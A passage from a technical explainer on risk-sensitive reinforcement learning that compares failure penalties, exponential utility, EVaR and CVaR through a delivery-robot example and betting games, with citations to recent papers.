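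With a continuous range of actions, there may be no smallest nonzero hazard. Suppose the robot can choose how close to the crowd it walks, on a scale x from 0 to 1, and earns 10x extra points at a hazard of 0.01x². For small x, the gain is proportional to x but the hazard is proportional to x², so some positive x is worth the risk however large the penalty. At γ = 0.9 and a penalty of a million points, the best choice is x ≈ 0.0005. The lifetime ruin probability is still 1, but the robot lasts about 400 million trips on average, which most owners would accept.

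In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. The goal is for the agent to prefer actions with a lifetime ruin probability below p to actions above p. They assume that actions above p lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty works only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they also note that q can't exceed p, and in that case no penalty meets the condition. The extension can work only if there is a gap between the two kinds of action, with the ruin probability of the dangerous ones well above p. The delivery robot has such a gap, since one route has a hazard of 1% and the other has none.

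If every route carries some hazard, a penalty can only make the robot choose the least hazardous one. Suppose the safer route has a hazard of 0.1% and γ = 0.9. The robot takes this route if the penalty C is above about 310, and then lasts 1,000 trips on average. A larger penalty can't make it last longer. If the robot can also stay in the depot and earn nothing, it does so once C exceeds 79,920. It is then safe but makes no deliveries. This policy is optimal under the theorem because no other policy avoids failure for certain.

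A penalty is also a poor way to choose a level of risk between these extremes. In the original example at γ = 0.9, the robot always goes direct when C is below 190 and always takes the safe route when it is above 190. At exactly 190, any mixture of the two routes is optimal. Massiani and colleagues conclude from a similar example that penalties alone are unsuited to tasks where the designer allows a limited risk, a difficulty that also affects methods that tune the penalty automatically with a Lagrange multiplier. Geibel and Wysotzki object that a designer who sets a penalty doesn't know what probability of failure will result. The designer can measure it afterward and adjust the penalty, but this takes many runs when failures are rare.

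### When gains compound

In the 60% bet, a fixed penalty stops deterring the agent once its wealth is large enough. Suppose an agent with wealth W has one bet left and must stake everything or nothing. Staking everything has an expected value of 0.6 · 2W − 0.4C, which is more than W when W > 2C. A penalty of $1,000 therefore deters the agent only while it has less than $2,000.

A longer game weakens the penalty further. An agent that starts with $1 and goes all in for n rounds has an expected final wealth of 1.2ⁿ dollars and will almost certainly incur the penalty. With C = $1,000, it never bets if the game lasts 37 rounds or fewer. At 38 rounds, it goes all in every time, with a 1 in 270 million chance of having anything left. Raising the penalty to $1 million only raises the threshold to 76 rounds.

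If the agent can stake any fraction of its wealth, it can avoid the penalty without becoming much more careful. By holding back one cent, it keeps almost all of the expected gain and never reaches zero. The designer could count any wealth below $1 as failure, but the penalty would then protect only that $1, because on the last bet the agent would hold back exactly $1 and stake the rest.

### When ending the run pays

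When the remaining rewards are mostly negative, an agent can do better by failing early. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for an idealized agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available, but it avoids such actions if all rewards are non-negative and some alternative is worth more than zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, though it would not change the agent's behavior in a task that never ends.

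Suppose the delivery robot gets lost and is 500 time steps from its destination. If it loses one point per step and earns 100 for the delivery, carrying on is worth −400 without discounting. Driving into a canal is worth 0 before any penalty, so the robot scores higher by doing that unless the penalty exceeds 400. The required penalty depends on the worst situation the robot can get into, which its designers may not have thought of. In the satellite example, Massiani and colleagues needed a penalty of 136 when they subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster.

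The same incentive can appear when designers end training runs early to enforce safety limits. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm using a method that turns each violation of a limit into a chance of ending the run. This scales down the rewards at that point, including negative ones, so penalties for wasted power or jerky movement shrink when the robot breaks a limit. To avoid this, they made every such term a non-negative reward, for example by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalizing jerky movement.

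Making all rewards positive can create the opposite problem, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls survival bias. In a simple test from *DERAIL* (2020), an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a terminal state that ends the run. The agent should never enter the terminal state if each step earns +1 point, and should enter it immediately if each step earns −1. If the terminal state represents a completed delivery, an agent with positive step rewards may put off completing it.

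### Learning with a large penalty

The theorem describes an agent that has already found the optimal policy, but an oversized penalty can do harm while an agent is still learning. Suppose a route has a 0.1% hazard per trip and the penalty is 10,000 points. The penalty lowers the average reward by 10 points per trip, but the agent has a 90% chance of making 100 trips without incurring it. Estimating the average to within about one point takes around 100,000 trips, which destroy about 100 robots. With a penalty ten times as large, the same precision takes 100 times as many trips. *CSPO* (2026) also warns that large penalty coefficients can make policy updates noisier and the policy itself too conservative.

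An agent that has experienced the penalty may also stop exploring. According to *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a walking robot trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. In Thomas and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, larger values of C led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower learning.

Some popular algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, to help it explore. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove that no finite penalty then recovers the safe policy exactly, although a large enough one comes as close as the designer wants. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the one the safe policy favors, so the designer can make the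 agent always take that action after training.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee in another way. The theorem requires that lowering the value of unviable states leaves the value of viable ones unchanged. A neural network estimates both with the same parameters, so a huge penalty for unviable states can distort the values of nearby viable ones. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis no longer holds in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety.

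Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. This keeps an unskilled agent from learning to avoid crashes by not moving. But the agent crashes most often at the start, when the penalty is smallest, so the early stages have to take place where a crash does no lasting damage.

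## How does exponential utility weigh the chance of ruin?

A failure penalty changes the rewards but still averages them in the usual way. Exponential utility keeps the rewards and changes the average. The agent scores each run by exp(−βR), where R is the run's return and β > 0 sets its risk aversion, and it prefers the policy with the lowest average score. Converting that average back into points gives the entropic risk measure (ERM):

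ERM_β[R] = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βR)]

The entropic risk measure (ERM) is the guaranteed number of points that the agent values equally with the random return. When the return is certain, the ERM equals it. When the return varies, the ERM lies below the mean and falls toward the worst possible return as the risk-aversion parameter β grows. In *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, Biswas and Borkar (2023) trace the criterion to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson on Markov decision processes. The criterion appealed to researchers who wanted to account for fluctuations around the mean, and it is closely related to methods for controlling a system whose model may be wrong.

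### One trip by the robot

Suppose the delivery robot makes a single trip. The safe route has an ERM of exactly 80 points, whatever β is. The direct route returns 90 points with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, so the robot prefers the safe route when

0.99 · exp(−90β) + 0.01 > exp(−80β)

This holds once β exceeds about 0.045 per point. At that value, a run that ends in destruction weighs about 57 times as much as a completed trip.

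The threshold depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the robot faces the same choice but the threshold falls to 0.0045. A value of β taken from one task therefore means little in another.

For small β, a simpler formula gives nearly the same value:

ERM_β[R] ≈ E[R] − (β/2) · Var[R]

Treating exponential utility as a penalty on variance can be badly wrong for rare disasters. The direct route has a mean return of 89.1 and a variance of about 80, so with a variance penalty the robot would not switch to the safe route until β reached 0.23, five times the true threshold. The exact formula also includes all the higher moments of the return, which matter most when a large loss has a small probability.

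Exponential utility also changes how large the failure penalty must be for the robot to switch to the safe route. The table gives this penalty for a single trip.

| Hazard of the direct route | Penalty needed, risk-neutral | Penalty needed, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 | 154 |
| 0.1% | 9,910 | 377 |
| 0.01% | 99,910 | 606 |

For a risk-neutral robot, the required penalty grows about tenfold each time the hazard falls to a tenth. With exponential utility, it grows by about 230 points each time, so a designer who misjudges the hazard by a factor of ten can allow for the error with a modest increase in the penalty.

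### Planning with products

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Let W(s) be the lowest achievable average of exp(−β × remaining rewards) from state s. Without discounting, it satisfies a multiplicative version of the Bellman equation:

W(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−βr) · W(s′)

where r is the reward on the way to s′. The value in points is V(s) = −(1/β) · log W(s). The agent can work backward from the end of the task, as with the ordinary Bellman equation.

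This works because rewards already collected multiply every option's score by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. The agent can ignore its past earnings, and a plan that is best at the start is still best when its later steps arrive. Biswas and Borkar point out that the obvious alternative, a weighted sum of mean and variance, lacks this time consistency. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, describe the underlying rule as a tower property. Taking the ERM of what follows each possible event, and then the ERM over those events, gives the same number as taking the ERM of the whole return at once. According to the paper, ERM is the only risk measure based solely on the distribution of returns that has this property. (The plain mean and the worst case, which also have it, are ERM's limits as β goes to zero and to infinity.)

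Suppose the robot again plans for 1,000 trips without discounting, but now with β = 0.01. After the last trip, W is 1. On the last trip, the direct route scores 0.4125 and the safe route 0.4493, so the robot goes direct. The direct route also scores lower on the trip before that, but the safe route scores lower on every earlier trip. The robot therefore takes the direct route twice, compared with 11 times for a risk-neutral robot, and its chance of destruction falls from 10.5% to about 2%. If β is above 0.045, it never takes the direct route.

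### A bound on the probability of ruin

Exponential utility gives an explicit guarantee to an agent that is ruined when its wealth runs out. Suppose the agent starts with wealth w, and every change in wealth X that it accepts satisfies

E[exp(−βX)] ≤ 1

given everything that has happened so far. This is the same as ERM_β[X] ≥ 0, so the agent accepts only changes that it considers at least as good as no change. Then its lifetime ruin probability is at most exp(−βw).

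To prove this, let Wₜ be the agent's wealth after t steps and let Mₜ = exp(−βWₜ). Each step multiplies M by exp(−βX), which averages at most 1, so the expected value of M never rises from its starting value of exp(−βw). Suppose the process stops at ruin, when wealth is zero or less and M is therefore at least 1. Because M is never negative, its expected value at any step T is at least the probability that ruin has occurred by then. That probability is therefore at most exp(−βw) for every T, so the same bound holds over the agent's whole lifetime.

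The bound can be exact. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets $1 on a coin flip that it wins with probability 0.6. The condition holds when β is at most log 1.5, or about 0.405. At that value, the bound on ruin for an agent with $10 is exp(−4.05), or 1.7%, which equals its actual probability of ever losing everything.

The proof does not require a limit on the number of bets or a fixed set of odds, but the agent must be able to decline a bet. An agent that has to pay rent loses money even when it does nothing, and a certain loss violates the condition.

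The protection also depends on wealth, and a poor agent has very little. Suppose the agent must stake either everything or nothing on the 60% bet. It accepts when

0.6 · exp(−βW) + 0.4 · exp(βW) ≤ 1

which holds whenever βW is below 0.405. With β = 0.01 per dollar, an agent with $41 declines and keeps its money, whereas an agent with $40 accepts a 40% chance of ruin. An agent that starts with $1 and can play as often as it likes keeps going all in until it reaches $64. It has to win six times in a row, so it goes broke with a probability of about 95%. This does not violate the bound, which for a starting wealth of $1 is 99%.

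If the agent may stake any amount, its preferred stake in the last round is log(1.5)/(2β), or about $20, however rich it is. An agent with $2,000 risks 1% of its wealth, and an agent with less than $20 stakes everything. The agent can ignore its past earnings, but for the same reason it treats a $20 loss the same way whether it has thousands left or nothing. A designer can raise β to protect poorer agents, but richer agents will then stake a smaller share of their wealth and grow more slowly. Still, the exponential agent stops staking everything once it is rich enough, unlike the risk-neutral agent, which never stops.

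### Risk aversion that fades

Discounting undoes much of this protection. It multiplies the return from step t onward by γ^t, so from that step the agent behaves as if its risk aversion were βγ^t instead of β. At γ = 0.9, this effective risk aversion falls by a factor of about ten every 22 steps.

The Bellman equation for a given β depends on the value at βγ, which depends on the value at βγ², and so on. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that a finite MDP has an optimal policy that follows a fixed rule after a finite number of steps. That rule maximizes expected return and has the lowest variance among the rules that do.

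One of their examples is a series of lotteries with a prize of 7. In each lottery, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. Each lottery takes two steps. With a risk aversion of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the optimal agent takes the payment of 1 in the first four lotteries, then pays for the 80% chance in all later ones. This plan is worth about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best plan that never changes.

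At γ = 0.9, the delivery robot takes the safe route only while its effective risk aversion is above about 0.00048. If it starts at β = 0.05, it makes about 45 safe trips, then takes the direct route every time until it is destroyed. A starting β ten times as large delays the switch by only 22 trips. The lifetime ruin probability at this γ is 1 for every β, the same as with no risk aversion. At γ = 0.99, the robot keeps taking the safe route, but only because a risk-neutral robot would also choose it.

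The calculation so far uses static risk, which measures the whole return once. Evan Porteus proposed an alternative in 1975 that keeps β fixed by applying the ERM again at every step:

V(s) = max over a of ERM_β[r + γV(s′)]

In this nested version, the robot with γ = 0.9 always takes the safe route if β is above about 0.00051, so its lifetime ruin probability is zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a worse failure. At each step, an agent can take a safe action that earns 0, or a risky one that earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to an absorbing state where it loses 10 points per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral values are about 0.92 for the risky action and 0.83 for the safe one. With nested ERM and a risk parameter of 0.1, the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one about −47.6.

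However, the nested value is no longer the ERM of the return. Thoppe and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the nested value is at most the static value. They also show that the policy with the best nested value need not have the best static value, even among policies that never change. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for a given policy, the gap between the two values shrinks at least in proportion to β as β approaches zero.

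Whether a designer should prefer a static or a nested objective depends on what failure means in the task. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, note that an agent with a static objective may visit high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control. An agent with a nested objective avoids such states at every step, which can make it too conservative. Static risk is the natural measure for an investor who will spend the total at the end. But if failure is irreversible and will matter as much in year ten as it does today, there is little reason to make the agent less careful to avoid it later merely because its rewards are discounted.

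### Leaving out the discount

Without discounting, β doesn't fade, but the value can be minus infinity. Su and colleagues study an agent that loses 0.2 points per step and continues after each step with probability 0.9. It lasts 10 steps on average, so its expected return is −2. Long runs are rare, but their weight in the ERM grows exponentially with their length. Each further step multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the weight by exp(0.2β), so the average is finite only if

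0.9 · exp(0.2β) < 1

which requires β to be below about 0.53. The ERM is about −3.7 at β = 0.4 and −6.1 at β = 0.5, and at 0.53 it is minus infinity. If every policy has a value of minus infinity, the agent can't tell a good one from a bad one.

A discounted agent with γ = 0.9 that loses 0.2 per step forever also has a return of −2, but that return is certain, so its ERM is −2 for every β. A discount factor is therefore equivalent to a constant hazard only for risk-neutral agents. Su and colleagues conclude that, for a risk-averse agent, a discount factor is the wrong way to model a run that may end at random.

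When the undiscounted value is finite, some fixed policy is provably optimal, and the agent can find it with adapted versions of standard planning algorithms. Earlier results required all rewards to have the same sign. This one allows mixed signs but assumes that the run eventually ends under every policy. That assumption fits a gambler who can go home, but it excludes problems in which a robot can take the safe route forever.

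For such a robot, the designer can use the long-run average of the ERM:

lim −(1/(βN)) · log E[exp(−β(r₁ + … + r_N))], as N → ∞

Always taking the safe route is worth 80 points per trip. If a policy has a lifetime ruin probability p above zero, some fixed share of its runs ends early with a limited return. Those runs keep the average inside the logarithm above a fixed positive number however large N becomes, so the logarithm divided by N approaches zero as N grows. Every policy that can lead to ruin is therefore worth 0 points per trip, even if p is tiny and the surviving robots earn very high returns. With this objective and any β above zero, the robot that could make 20 dangerous moves to richer districts stays where it is.

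This protection can be far too strong. Suppose a robot with β = 0.01 could double its earnings from 80 to 160 points per trip by accepting a one-time, one-in-a-trillion chance of destruction. It would refuse if it had 35 or more trips ahead of it. If every policy carries some chance of ruin, they are all worth zero, so the objective does not favor the least dangerous one. Howard and Matheson avoided this issue in their original long-run problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out an absorbing failure state.

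### Choosing β through a probability

Designers rarely have a reason to prefer β = 0.05 to β = 0.02. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces β with a probability α between 0 and 1:

EVaR_α[R] = max over β > 0 of ( ERM_β[R] + (log α)/β )

Strictly, this is a supremum, because the best β may be infinite. The derivation resembles the proof of the ruin bound. When R is at or below some level x, exp(−β(R − x)) is at least 1, so the probability of such a return is at most exp(βx) · E[exp(−βR)]. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for x gives the expression in brackets. For each β, the chance of a return at or below that x is therefore at most α, and EVaR uses the β that gives the highest x.

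As α approaches 1, EVaR approaches the mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case. EVaR also scales with the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the agent's choices. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of returns, and *RASR* (2022) shows that EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α. For one trip on the direct route with α = 5%, the CVaR is 72 points and the EVaR is about 21. An agent using EVaR is therefore more cautious than α suggests.

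Su and colleagues tested EVaR on a gambler who starts with between 1 and 7 units of capital, each equally likely, and stops on reaching 7. In each round, the gambler can quit and keep the capital or bet any whole number of units, winning the bet with probability 0.68. The return is the final capital, or −1 if the gambler goes broke. They computed the best policy for four values of α and simulated 7,000 games with each.

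| α | Policy | Final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always quits at once | Spread evenly from 1 to 7 |
| 0.4 | Bets 1 unit while holding more than 1, quits at 1 | 1 or 7 |
| 0.7 | Risks losing all capital | −1 or 7 |
| 0.9 | Makes larger bets | −1 or 7 |

At α = 0.2 and 0.4, the gambler never goes broke. The odds strongly favor betting. Quitting at once yields 4 units on average, while the policy for α = 0.4 yields about 5.4 and reaches the cap in about 74% of games. A gambler who also bets the last unit would average about 6.0 but go broke in 12% of games. The gambler at α = 0.4 gives up about 0.6 units on average to remove that risk.

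The gambler's probability of ruin is zero at both α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, so α is not that probability. In this game, the probability becomes positive somewhere between α = 0.4 and α = 0.7. The designer can't work out where from the definition of EVaR alone, and has to compute the policy and check what it does.

To find an EVaR policy, Su and colleagues solve the ERM problem for a series of β values and keep the best result. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses the same family of policies for other goals, such as keeping the return above a threshold. Over a horizon of H steps, solving for one β takes time proportional to H times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Solving for every β in a fine grid wastes much of this computation, because neighboring values often give the same policy. The policy with the best entropic bound also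 may not be the ERM policy that best meets the original goal, so the paper studies how the optimal policy changes over the whole range of β.

### Learning from samples

These calculations assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. If it has to estimate them, its ERM estimate can depend heavily on whether it has seen a failure, because rare failures make up so much of the exponential average. For one trip on the direct route at β = 0.05, the 1% of runs that end in destruction account for 48% of the average. After 100 trips, the agent has a 37% chance of having seen no failure, in which case it would estimate the route's ERM as 90 points, when the true value is about 77.

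The logarithm also complicates Q-learning. Each observed transition ordinarily gives an unbiased estimate of the updated value, but with ERM the agent must average over many transitions before it takes the logarithm. Thoppe and colleagues developed two Q-learning methods for the nested criterion that address this problem. In the first, the agent keeps a separate running estimate of the average inside the logarithm and updates it faster than the values. In the second, it learns the exponentials of the values directly, so that the average comes last and a single transition is enough for each update. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the right values with probability 1 in finite MDPs.

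Jonnalagadda and colleagues designed a method for larger problems, where the agent can't store a separate value for every state. They replace the logarithm of the average with a bound that is easier to estimate, using a learned model of the transitions. But the bound introduces an error that more data doesn't remove. Even when the learned model is exact, the method reduces to ordinary averaging with a reward adjusted for how unpredictable the next state is. That adjustment depends on the probabilities of the next states and not on how bad they are, so a 1% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of a short delay receive the same adjustment.

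Mortensen and Talebi derived the first limits on how much data nested ERM requires in discounted MDPs. They assume a simulator that can produce a sample transition from any state and action, and rewards between 0 and 1. To estimate all values to within ε in an MDP with S states and A actions, some problems require a number of samples of at least the order of

(SA / (ε²β²)) · exp(β/(1 − γ))

ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm needed a number with exp(2β/(1 − γ)) in place of the exponential, and a further factor of 1/(1 − γ)². In October 2026, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the 2 from the exponent with a sharper analysis of the same algorithm. The remaining gap is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). For a risk-neutral agent, the requirement is of the order of SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), with no exponential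 term.

The exponential term depends on β multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). At β = 0.5, the term is about 150 for γ = 0.9 and about 5 × 10²¹ for γ = 0.99. An agent that plans ten times as far ahead has to be about a tenth as risk-averse to keep the term the same.

For the delivery robot, β must be converted to the scale on which the highest reward is 1, so 0.05 per point becomes 4.5. At γ = 0.9, the exponential term is then about 3 × 10¹⁹. But the nested criterion favors the safe route even at β = 0.0006 per point, where the term is 1.7. If the hazard of the direct route were 0.1% instead of 1%, favoring the safe route would require a β of about 0.005 per point, and the term would be about 80. These are worst-case figures, and a problem as simple as the robot's needs far less data. Still, a designer who chooses a large β as a precaution, without knowing the hazard, risks needing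 much more data than a smaller β would require.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi proved in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (November 2026) that the exponential term is also unavoidable in the worst case when an agent learns only from a fixed set of past records. The amount of data needed also grows with the mismatch between the records and the situations that the best policy would encounter. Their algorithm lowers its value estimates where there are few records, so that the agent doesn't choose an action merely because the few records of it happen to include no failures.

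## Does optimizing the worst outcomes with CVaR prevent ruin?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over only the worst runs, while exponential utility takes every run into account. An agent that maximizes CVaR at a level α of 5% chooses the policy with the highest mean return over that policy's worst 5% of runs. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible return.

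An equivalent formula, due to Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, is easier to optimize:

CVaR_α[R] = max over y of ( y − (1/α) · E[max(y − R, 0)] )

Here y is a target, and max(y − R, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which a run misses the target. Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the best target is the value at risk (VaR), the return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest.

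For one trip by the delivery robot on the direct route, the best target is 90 points whenever α is above 1%. The robot has a 1% chance of falling 90 points short of that target, so the CVaR is 90 − 0.9/α. The safe route always returns 80 points, so it has the higher CVaR when α is below 9%. At α = 5%, the worst 5% of runs on the direct route are the 1% in which the robot is destroyed and earns 0 points and 4% in which it earns 90, for a mean of 72.

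### The 1/α cap

CVaR is also the lowest mean return that can result from changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no probability may grow by a factor of more than 1/α. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a "perturbation budget". At α = 5%, the probability of a failure can be multiplied by at most 20, however bad the failure is. Exponential utility has no such cap, because the weight of a failure grows with the size of the loss.

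The robot therefore still accepts a small enough risk of destruction. If the direct route has a hazard h below α, its CVaR for one trip is 90 · (1 − h/α), which is above 80 when h is below α/9. At α = 5%, the robot accepts a hazard of up to 0.56%, compared with 11% for a risk-neutral robot making a single trip. It accepts a higher hazard when the reward is larger. At a hazard of 4%, the robot is destroyed in four fifths of the worst 5% of runs, but it still takes the direct route if a completed trip is worth more than 400 points.

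A failure penalty helps less with CVaR than with exponential utility. At α = 5%, the robot avoids a 1% hazard on a single trip without a penalty, but it needs a penalty of 410 points to avoid a 0.1% hazard and 4,910 points to avoid a 0.01% hazard. A risk-neutral robot needs penalties about 20 times as large at the two lower hazards. But the penalty needed with CVaR still grows roughly tenfold each time the hazard falls to a tenth.

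CVaR does put a limit on the probability of ruin under some conditions. Suppose the agent has an option that is certain to return S, no run can return more than M, and every run that ends in ruin returns at most L, which is less than S. If a policy's ruin probability p were α or more, its CVaR would be at most L, and the agent would prefer the certain option. If p is below α, ruined runs make up a share p/α of the worst runs and the others return at most M. The policy can therefore match the certain option only if

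p ≤ α · (M − S)/(M − L)

For one trip, this gives the same 0.56%. So α is an upper limit on the probability of ruin that the agent accepts, and the actual probability can be much lower.

CVaR also scales with the rewards, so discounting doesn't weaken its risk aversion as it does with static exponential utility. Suppose the robot uses α = 5% and has n trips left, without discounting. If it takes the direct route now, 1% of runs earn nothing more, and these make up a fifth of the worst 5%. The other runs earn at most 90n points, so the CVaR of what follows is at most 72n. Always taking the safe route earns 80n. The same argument works for any discount factor, so this robot never takes the direct route.

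At a hazard of 0.01%, however, optimizing CVaR no longer protects the robot. With γ = 0.9, always going direct has a CVaR of about 882 points, compared with 800 for always taking the safe route. The robot therefore goes direct, and if it keeps doing so, it is eventually destroyed with probability 1.

In this example, the worst 5% of runs are those in which the robot is destroyed within about 513 trips. A robot that survives longer has already earned enough to stay out of that group, so nothing it does afterward affects the CVaR, even driving into a canal on trip 600. Rigter (2022) showed in his thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and he developed an algorithm that chooses the one with the highest expected return. This would stop the robot from destroying itself needlessly, but the robot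 would still take the direct route, because that route also has the higher expected return.

With one round of the 60% bet left, an agent that maximizes CVaR, the mean wealth in the worst fraction α of outcomes, stakes nothing if α is below 80% and everything if α is above 80%. No value of α makes the agent strictly prefer a moderate stake in that round.

### When failure is too common

CVaR can also fail to distinguish safer policies from more dangerous ones if every policy has a ruin probability of at least α. Suppose a robot has to make one trip through a flood. One route destroys it with probability 10% and the other with probability 90%, and a destroyed robot scores 0 points. At α = 5%, the worst 5% of runs on either route all end in destruction, so both routes have a CVaR of 0. An agent that maximizes CVaR therefore has no reason to prefer the safer route.

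Adding a failure penalty doesn't help, because it lowers both values by the same amount. Raising α above 10% would separate these two routes, but to choose that α the designer needs some idea of how dangerous the safest available policy is. A smaller α, which a designer might choose as a precaution, makes the problem worse.

If the agent earns rewards before it fails, CVaR can often differ between policies that make ruin certain. Suppose a robot earns 90 points per completed trip, without discounting, until it is destroyed. If the chance of destruction is 1% per trip, the worst 5% of runs end within six trips and earn about 184 points on average. If the chance is 0.1%, they end within 52 trips and earn about 2,242 points. Ruin is certain in both cases, but optimizing CVaR favors the smaller hazard because a robot that fails later earns more. These earnings also weaken the limit that CVaR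 places on the probability of ruin, since a run that earns a lot before it fails may not count among the worst runs.

### Static and nested CVaR

The CVaR of the whole return is a static measure and, unlike the exponential criterion, is not time-consistent. For example, a robot first receives a bonus of 50 points with probability 0.5 and keeps it whatever happens next. It then makes one trip and can choose its route based on whether it got the bonus. The table gives the CVaR of each plan at α = 5%.

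| Route after a bonus | Route after no bonus | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 80 |
| Safe | Direct | 81 |
| Direct | Safe | 77 |
| Direct | Direct | 77 |

The best plan is to take the direct route only after missing the bonus. With this plan, the worst 5% of all runs are the worst 10% of the runs without a bonus, so the effective level for those runs is 10%. This is above the 9% threshold at which the direct route becomes better. But if the robot misses the bonus and then recalculates at α = 5%, the direct route is worth 72 points and the safe route 80, so it would abandon the plan and take the safe route.

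The best route also depends on the robot's past earnings, even though the bonus has no effect on the roads or the crowd. A policy based only on the current state of the world can't follow this plan. For static CVaR, the best policy generally depends on the history of the run.

Nested CVaR, which reapplies the measure at every step, avoids both problems. Under it, the robot takes the safe route whether or not it received the bonus, and its original plan remains optimal at later steps.

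However, the nested value can be hard to interpret. In an example from Rigter's thesis, a process makes two random moves, each with two equally likely outcomes, A and B. The two worst of the four equally likely sequences have costs of 4 and 2. At α = 50%, static CVaR is the mean of these costs, 3. Nested CVaR counts only the worse outcome, A, at each move, which gives a cost of 4.

The gap can become much wider over many steps. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin 100 times and earns a point for each head. The worst half of runs earn about 46 points on average, but nested CVaR at α = 50% gives a value of 0 because it counts only the worse half of outcomes at each toss, which is always tails. This calculation leaves out the tendency of good and bad luck to cancel out, so an agent using it may reject gambles that are almost certain to produce a net gain over many steps.

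When the chance of ruin repeats, nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR, so a designer can't assume that applying the measure more often gives more protection. On the direct route at α = 5%, nested CVaR treats the 1% hazard on each trip as 20%. At that rate the robot would complete four trips on average, so the undiscounted nested value is 360 points. The static value is only 184, because the worst 5% of runs all end within the first six trips. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes nested CVaR as capable of producing behavior that is either too conservative or too optimistic.

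### Keeping track of past rewards

An agent can optimize static CVaR exactly if it tracks the reward it has earned. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) describe the method that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced in 2011. The agent fixes the target y in the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula and looks for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below y. This shortfall is an ordinary expected value, so a version of the Bellman equation applies. The agent repeats the calculation for other targets and chooses the target that gives the highest CVaR.

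To make this work, the designer includes in the state the amount the agent still needs to reach the target. If that amount is y and the agent earns r, it becomes (y − r)/γ. In the bonus example, γ is 1 and the best target is 90 points. After a bonus, the robot needs another 40, which the safe route is certain to provide. Without a bonus it needs 90, so the safe route always falls 10 points short. The direct route falls 90 points short, but only 1% of the time, for an average shortfall of 0.9, so the robot takes the direct route.

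Once the state includes the remaining target, the agent doesn't need any other information about the past or to randomize its choices. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this result for problems with a finite horizon, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar record of accumulated costs for other static risk measures. The agent doesn't need such a record in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), where it only decides when to stop and receives a single payment that depends on the state at that time. It has no earlier earnings to add, so a rule based on the current state and time is enough.

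The extra variable makes the problem harder to solve because it can take any value in a continuous range. Bäuerle and Ott's method also gives the agent no reward until the end of the run, when it learns the final shortfall. A run with an infinite horizon never ends, so an algorithm that starts by estimating every value as zero will keep all its estimates at zero.

Muni and colleagues solve this by rewarding the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. With a target of 90, the robot gets 50 points for the bonus, then only 40 of the 80 points from the safe route, because the rest would take it past the target. These rewards lead to the same best policy, but they keep the values within fixed limits, and repeated updates converge from any bounded starting estimate. The method divides the remaining target into a grid, and the error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. One calculation covers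 every starting target, and so every value of α.

### The failure of a popular shortcut

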